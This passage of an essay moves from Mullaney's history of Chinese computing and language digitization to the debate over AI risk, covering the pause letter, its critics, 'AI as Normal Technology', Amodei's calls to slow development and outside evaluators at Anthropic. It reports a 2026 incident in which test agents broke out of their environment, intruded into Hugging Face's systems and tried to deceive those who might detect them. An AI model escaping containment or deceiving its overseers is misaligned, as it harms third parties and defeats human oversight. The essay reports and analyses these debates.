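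David compares the process to drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If the leading colour's advantage grows without limit, one colour's share will approach 100 percent, but nobody can tell at the start which one. Small accidents early on have the most influence. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

The word "wrong" depends on there having been a better keyboard. David's candidate was the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and he cited US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. An article from the Independent Institute explains that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, conducted the experiments, and that a careful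 government study in 1956 found QWERTY typists about as fast as Dvorak typists or faster. David was still answering the sceptics in 1999, in a paper titled *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*

Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, says the dispute is about whether the outcome was both regrettable in hindsight and somehow avoidable at the time. For typing in English, the sceptics who doubt that it was regrettable have the stronger case. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) even concludes that in 1873 the layout was about as close to optimal as its designers could get, though for a problem that soon disappeared.

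Mullaney's argument doesn't depend on David being right. Both sides are arguing about how fast people can type in English. Dvorak's keyboard rearranges the letters, but pressing A still produces an A, so it would not have helped someone writing Chinese. Mullaney remarks that Western criticisms of QWERTY give some of the clearest illustrations of the power of "normal" typing.

Langlois's test is still useful for Mullaney's case. The neglect of Chinese in early computers was regrettable but only partly avoidable. A home computer with five times the memory of an Apple II would have been very expensive in the late 1970s, however open-minded its designers were. But they could have made it easier to add characters later. Chinese engineers eventually added them with extra memory cards and altered software. So the provincialism Mullaney describes was real, but it doesn't account for the whole delay.

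### Did Chinese input lead to AI?

In *The Chinese Computer*, Mullaney makes the larger claim that China and the non-Western world "saved the Western-designed computer" from its limitations. Moser calls this an exaggeration and thinks it contradicts the international collaboration the book documents. Mullaney himself has described the subject as a story of engineers all over the world, and Caldwell was an American working in Massachusetts.

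Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences goes further in saying that the book shows how Chinese input led computing to today's predictive text and AI. Chinese systems did have these features early. Mullaney says that in the 1980s they already suggested the next character, so a user who typed *bei* ("north") would see *jing*, to make "Beijing".

In his more careful review, *From Typewriting to Hypowriting?*, John Cayley finds the resemblance between choosing from an input method's suggestions and prompting a language model "striking" and "powerfully suggestive". But he calls it an analogy, and he dates the change in how computers model language to the 2010s, when a new kind of machine learning arrived. He also doubts that hypography is a new kind of writing, arguing that all writing uses a code and that English letters have no immediate connection to what they mean either.

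An early resemblance between Chinese input and language models is weak evidence that one influenced the other. To show descent, a historian would need to find researchers, papers or software that carried the idea between them. The idea of predicting text also had other sources. By 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English text. The argument against inevitability doesn't depend on this claim of descent, only on the fact that other ways of writing with a computer existed and worked.

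### Languages still waiting

Mullaney has since turned to languages that have lacked China's market or its engineers. He directs SILICON, the Stanford Initiative on Language Inclusion and Conservation in Old and New Media, which brings speakers together with technology companies and standards bodies. In Stanford University's *Stanford initiative seeks to bring more languages online*, he compares the work to wedding planning, because supplying a missing piece may take only a phone call or a plane ticket.

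In February 2026 Mullaney, Pava and three others published a white paper, *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, through Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They count more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000-plus living languages as digitally disadvantaged, meaning they lack the fonts, keyboards, text or software needed for full use on computers. They also sort languages into five levels of support.

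| Level | What the language has | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | No sign of digital support | 3,996 | Muruwari |
| Emerging | Some digital content or encoding tools | 3,304 | Naxi |
| Ascending | Some spell-checking, localised tools or machine translation | 401 | Hokkien |
| Vital | Several tools of these kinds and some speech processing | 95 | Urdu, Māori |
| Thriving | All of these and virtual assistants | 33 | English, Chinese, Latin |

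About 93 percent of the languages are in the first two rows. The number of speakers does not determine a language's row, since Hokkien has tens of millions of speakers and Latin has almost none. Reformers once thought the Chinese script was incompatible with modern machines, but Chinese is now in the top group.

The paper proposes many uses for AI. Software that reads text from images can cut manual transcription time by at least half. Speech recognition could help even more, because a person may need an hour to transcribe one minute of audio. Image generators might extend a few sample characters into a complete font, saving months of drawing for a script like Naxi Dongba, which has over 1,000 characters. Researchers have also used a language model to expand a collection of texts in Nüshu, a rare script used by women in China, with experts checking the model's output.

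Pava and colleagues also warn that enthusiasm for AI could draw attention away from keyboards, fonts and spell-checkers, without which advanced AI is "largely irrelevant" to billions of people. AI needs text to learn from, and people can't produce much text in a language they can't type. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and their software splits text in some languages into many more tokens than English. Speakers of Bengali, Amharic or Santali therefore pay at least six times as much as English speakers for the same task. Pava and colleagues attribute this to design choices made without those speakers, which is the argument Mullaney makes about the keyboard.

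Above all, the paper says the speakers of a language should decide what happens to it, starting with whether to digitise it at all. It calls their consent and participation "the very conditions of legitimacy". They may choose not to use AI for some of the work, and they should control how others use recordings and texts in their language. Its model is Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit that built its own speech recognition from recordings by thousands of community members instead of relying on a big technology company.

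The paper also recommends a public index of which languages have which tools, technical training for speakers, and quality tests that communities help design. It also calls for researchers to work with companies and governments on the incentives that keep finished tools from reaching users. This last proposal is rather mild given the paper's own example of Urdu. Apple used a simpler Arabic style of lettering for Urdu, and readers who had long preferred another script had to wait until an open letter in 2014 helped persuade the company to adopt it.

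It is also not always clear who speaks for a community. Local elites supported the alterations to their own scripts that Mullaney describes in "Typing Is Dead", and the Chinese state chose pinyin for speakers of Cantonese as well as Mandarin. The white paper treats deliberation and support for dialects as essential, but gives little guidance on what to do when speakers disagree.

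## What the critique implies for the dispute over AI risk

The white paper on languages seems to be the closest Mullaney has come to a public position on AI. Pava and colleagues complain in it that most AI systems fail most of the world's language communities, a harm that people already suffer. Mullaney appears to have published nothing on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Readers who take a view on that risk from *Your Computer Is on Fire* are therefore drawing their own inference, and different parts of the book support different views.

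### Present fire and future fire

Mullaney's introduction never mentions extinction or alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The only AI research he describes is game-playing. He takes the victories of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov at chess and Google's AlphaGo over Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 as a sign that the frontier of research keeps moving. His list of things to question ranges from autonomous weapons to the white plastic of robots. His view that nobody can confidently forecast where harm will spread counts as much against predictions of catastrophe as against confident dismissals of it.

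Loeb, a reviewer, draws the contrast between present and future. Loeb recalls that in 1956 the critic Lewis Mumford warned of people worshipping the thinking machine as "a cybernetic god", when few of them had ever seen a computer. Critics of that period could only say that computers might catch fire one day, whereas Mullaney and his co-editors can say that computers are burning now. Loeb also thinks that many of the people once scorned as "doom mongers" had a fairly good sense of what was coming, which suggests that serious critics should still consider future harms. If Loeb is right, decades were lost by waiting until the harm was visible. Hicks, who teaches a university course on disasters, likewise writes in the second introduction that warning signs nearly always precede a disaster.

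The book's most direct advice on the dispute, in its final pages, is that observers of technology should avoid "both utopian dreamers and dystopian catastrophists". VentureBeat attributes the line to Benjamin Peters, who wrote the afterword, so it shouldn't be credited to Mullaney. Peters's reason is that technology will deliver neither its promises nor its curses. This is a confident forecast, yet two sentences later he writes that history will keep surprising people. He may only be objecting to predictions that give exact dates. Peters is willing to raise alarm himself. By Loeb's account, the same afterword sets computing against climate change and the pandemic and describes human suffering "on the brink of ruin".

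### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They asked whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace people, and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Two years earlier Mullaney had complained about "our most decidedly unelected industry leaders". The signatories also proposed more ordinary measures, including outside audits, watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

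Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter within days. They had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) with other colleagues, and the letter cited it in its first footnote. The paper's title describes language models as systems that string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. Gebru had also co-written *Gender Shades*, and Mitchell had supported Google's block on the word "gorilla", so two of the four had spent years on the failures that Mullaney lists.

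They agreed with some of the proposals, including watermarks, but thought that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. In their view, the signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They held people and companies responsible for these harms, not machines. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever a few privileged people decide to build, a position close to Mullaney's argument about the keyboard.

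The reply was not quite fair, because the signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the world with propaganda, and their line about unelected leaders was a complaint about power. But they said nothing about the people who label data for low wages, or those whose writing the models learn from.

The dispute has outlasted the models that started it. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

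Bender (2026) also criticizes the name of the field, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start, chosen because the researchers who wrote a 1955 grant proposal needed one label for their unrelated projects. Today the term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or transcribe speech. She argues that grouping these purpose-built systems together creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. Mullaney made much the same complaint about "the Cloud", and the point is useful against a firm that cites someone else's success at Go to sell software for identifying criminals by their faces. It no longer works against the newest language models, because a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. One such model found the 3-SAT algorithm.

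### Limited attention and shared causes

The case against talking about extinction is that it draws attention away from harm that people can already document. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and the end of humanity makes a more gripping story than the wages of content moderators. Talk of extinction may also suit the companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and because rules for future models cost a firm less than rules for the ones it sells today.

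The usual answer is that both kinds of harm can have the same causes. A company racing its rivals will test too little, whether it is making a camera that fails to track some customers or a model that escapes its makers' control. Secrecy stops outsiders from tracing either fault. Audits, incident reports and liability would help with both, and both sides of the 2023 dispute supported some of these remedies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for software that screens job applicants and for the most capable general-purpose models, so legislators can evidently address both kinds of harm at once.

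The overlap is only partial, though. A pause in training would not have raised any moderator's pay, nor would paying moderators well make an advanced model easier to control, so a foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the scarcity argument in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate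 harm than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines crowd other worries out of people's minds. But people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, whereas grant money and legislative time are limited, and the experiments didn't measure how anyone divides them. Reactions to a few headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage. Distraction may still occur where people make decisions, but anyone who now claims it does ought to look for evidence in budgets and statutes.

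### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts, as Peters does, but they give a mechanism in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object that optimists and pessimists both treat AI as something like a separate species, and argue that it is a tool people can and should keep under control.

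Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people and firms to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital or a bank takes far longer to change how it works, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. In the meantime, they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. They also reject technological determinism, including the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future.

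They prefer policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand damage and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. For example, keeping powerful models in a few companies' hands would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They present all this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

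Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers, and that AI that did AI research could remove the speed limit on invention. That November, members of the two camps wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would stay a normal technology until somebody built a system with strong general abilities, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive.

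A 2026 incident counts against the argument from slow adoption. AI agents at OpenAI reached outside their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (2026), an account of a discussion at the university's institute for human-centred AI, hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period and tried to deceive the people who might detect them. The political scientist Rob Reich said the apparent deception worried him more than the coordination.

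These agents were still in testing and nobody had adopted them, so the slow pace at which hospitals and banks adopt AI offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a break-in is a familiar kind of damage, and that resilience is exactly what its victim needs. But the incident makes it harder to classify loss of control as an imaginary future harm, because it has happened to a real company, the one that employed Mitchell when she signed the 2023 reply.

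### When the industry gives the warning

Mullaney criticized an industry that reassured people. In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He warned of loss of control over AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Mullaney's imaginary spokesman would have called the economic disruption "creative destruction". Amodei also complains that his company's warnings have brought accusations of hype and "doomerism", so the head of an AI company now has the street preacher's reputation that Mullaney resented humanists having.

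Much of what Mullaney objected to is still there. In the same essay, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and bring about a renaissance of democracy. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that well-directed AI systems are "likely to be among our best tools" for defending against careless or malicious ones. This is hard to distinguish from "we can always code our way out", except that Amodei also wants laws. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would make that judgment.

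Hicks describes the same habit of deference in the second introduction. When Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress in October 2019, most of his questioners assumed that the man who built Facebook could also fix it if he accepted responsibility. Hicks thought Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's questions about misinformation showed that Zuckerberg didn't understand the problem well enough to fix it. Amodei plainly knows his subject better than Zuckerberg knew his, but knowing how a system might fail doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

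In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) presses this point against Amodei. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. When the leading company asks everyone to slow down, it may be trying to preserve its lead.

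Amodei's November outline for legislation answers part of this objection. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without people setting the pace), and broader control over the pace of the most advanced work. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The leading company would reach these limits first, so a firm determined to keep its monopoly on repair would have reason not to propose them.

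Still, Amodei chose which dangers the law should cover. His five principles do not include biased policing software or the pay of data labellers. The firms may be giving up some control over how AI's harms are addressed while keeping a good deal of influence over which harms are recognized. Legislators who start from a company's draft would have to add the missing harms themselves.

### What outside evaluators can do

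The best evidence that the monopoly is weakening is an arrangement that began in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six of them work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic says it relies on evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

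HP and Google offered outsiders nothing like this when the webcam and the photo labels failed.

The limits became visible on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and tell readers when its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could accelerate other developers.

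The redactions matter more because, by METR's account, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't tell whether another expert would have read it differently. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Researchers could repeat *Gender Shades*, but outsiders would need access similar to METR's to repeat its assessment. Mullaney wrote that bias in code is "unavailable to human audit". In this case, a few people can do the audit, and everyone else has to rely on their conclusions about the hidden evidence.

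Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have the authority of the state, and a bank can't refuse them. METR came by invitation and can't order the company to change anything. Its staff are also technical experts, so the arrangement takes some power from the company without giving any to the moderators, data labellers or speakers of neglected languages whom Mullaney and his contributors write about. Mullaney's white paper requires consent from a language's speakers, but the public has no comparable say in METR's agreement with Anthropic.

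Unlike an invitation, a law can compel companies to act. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Elected legislators, not the companies, imposed these audits, and a company can't end them when they become inconvenient. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer.
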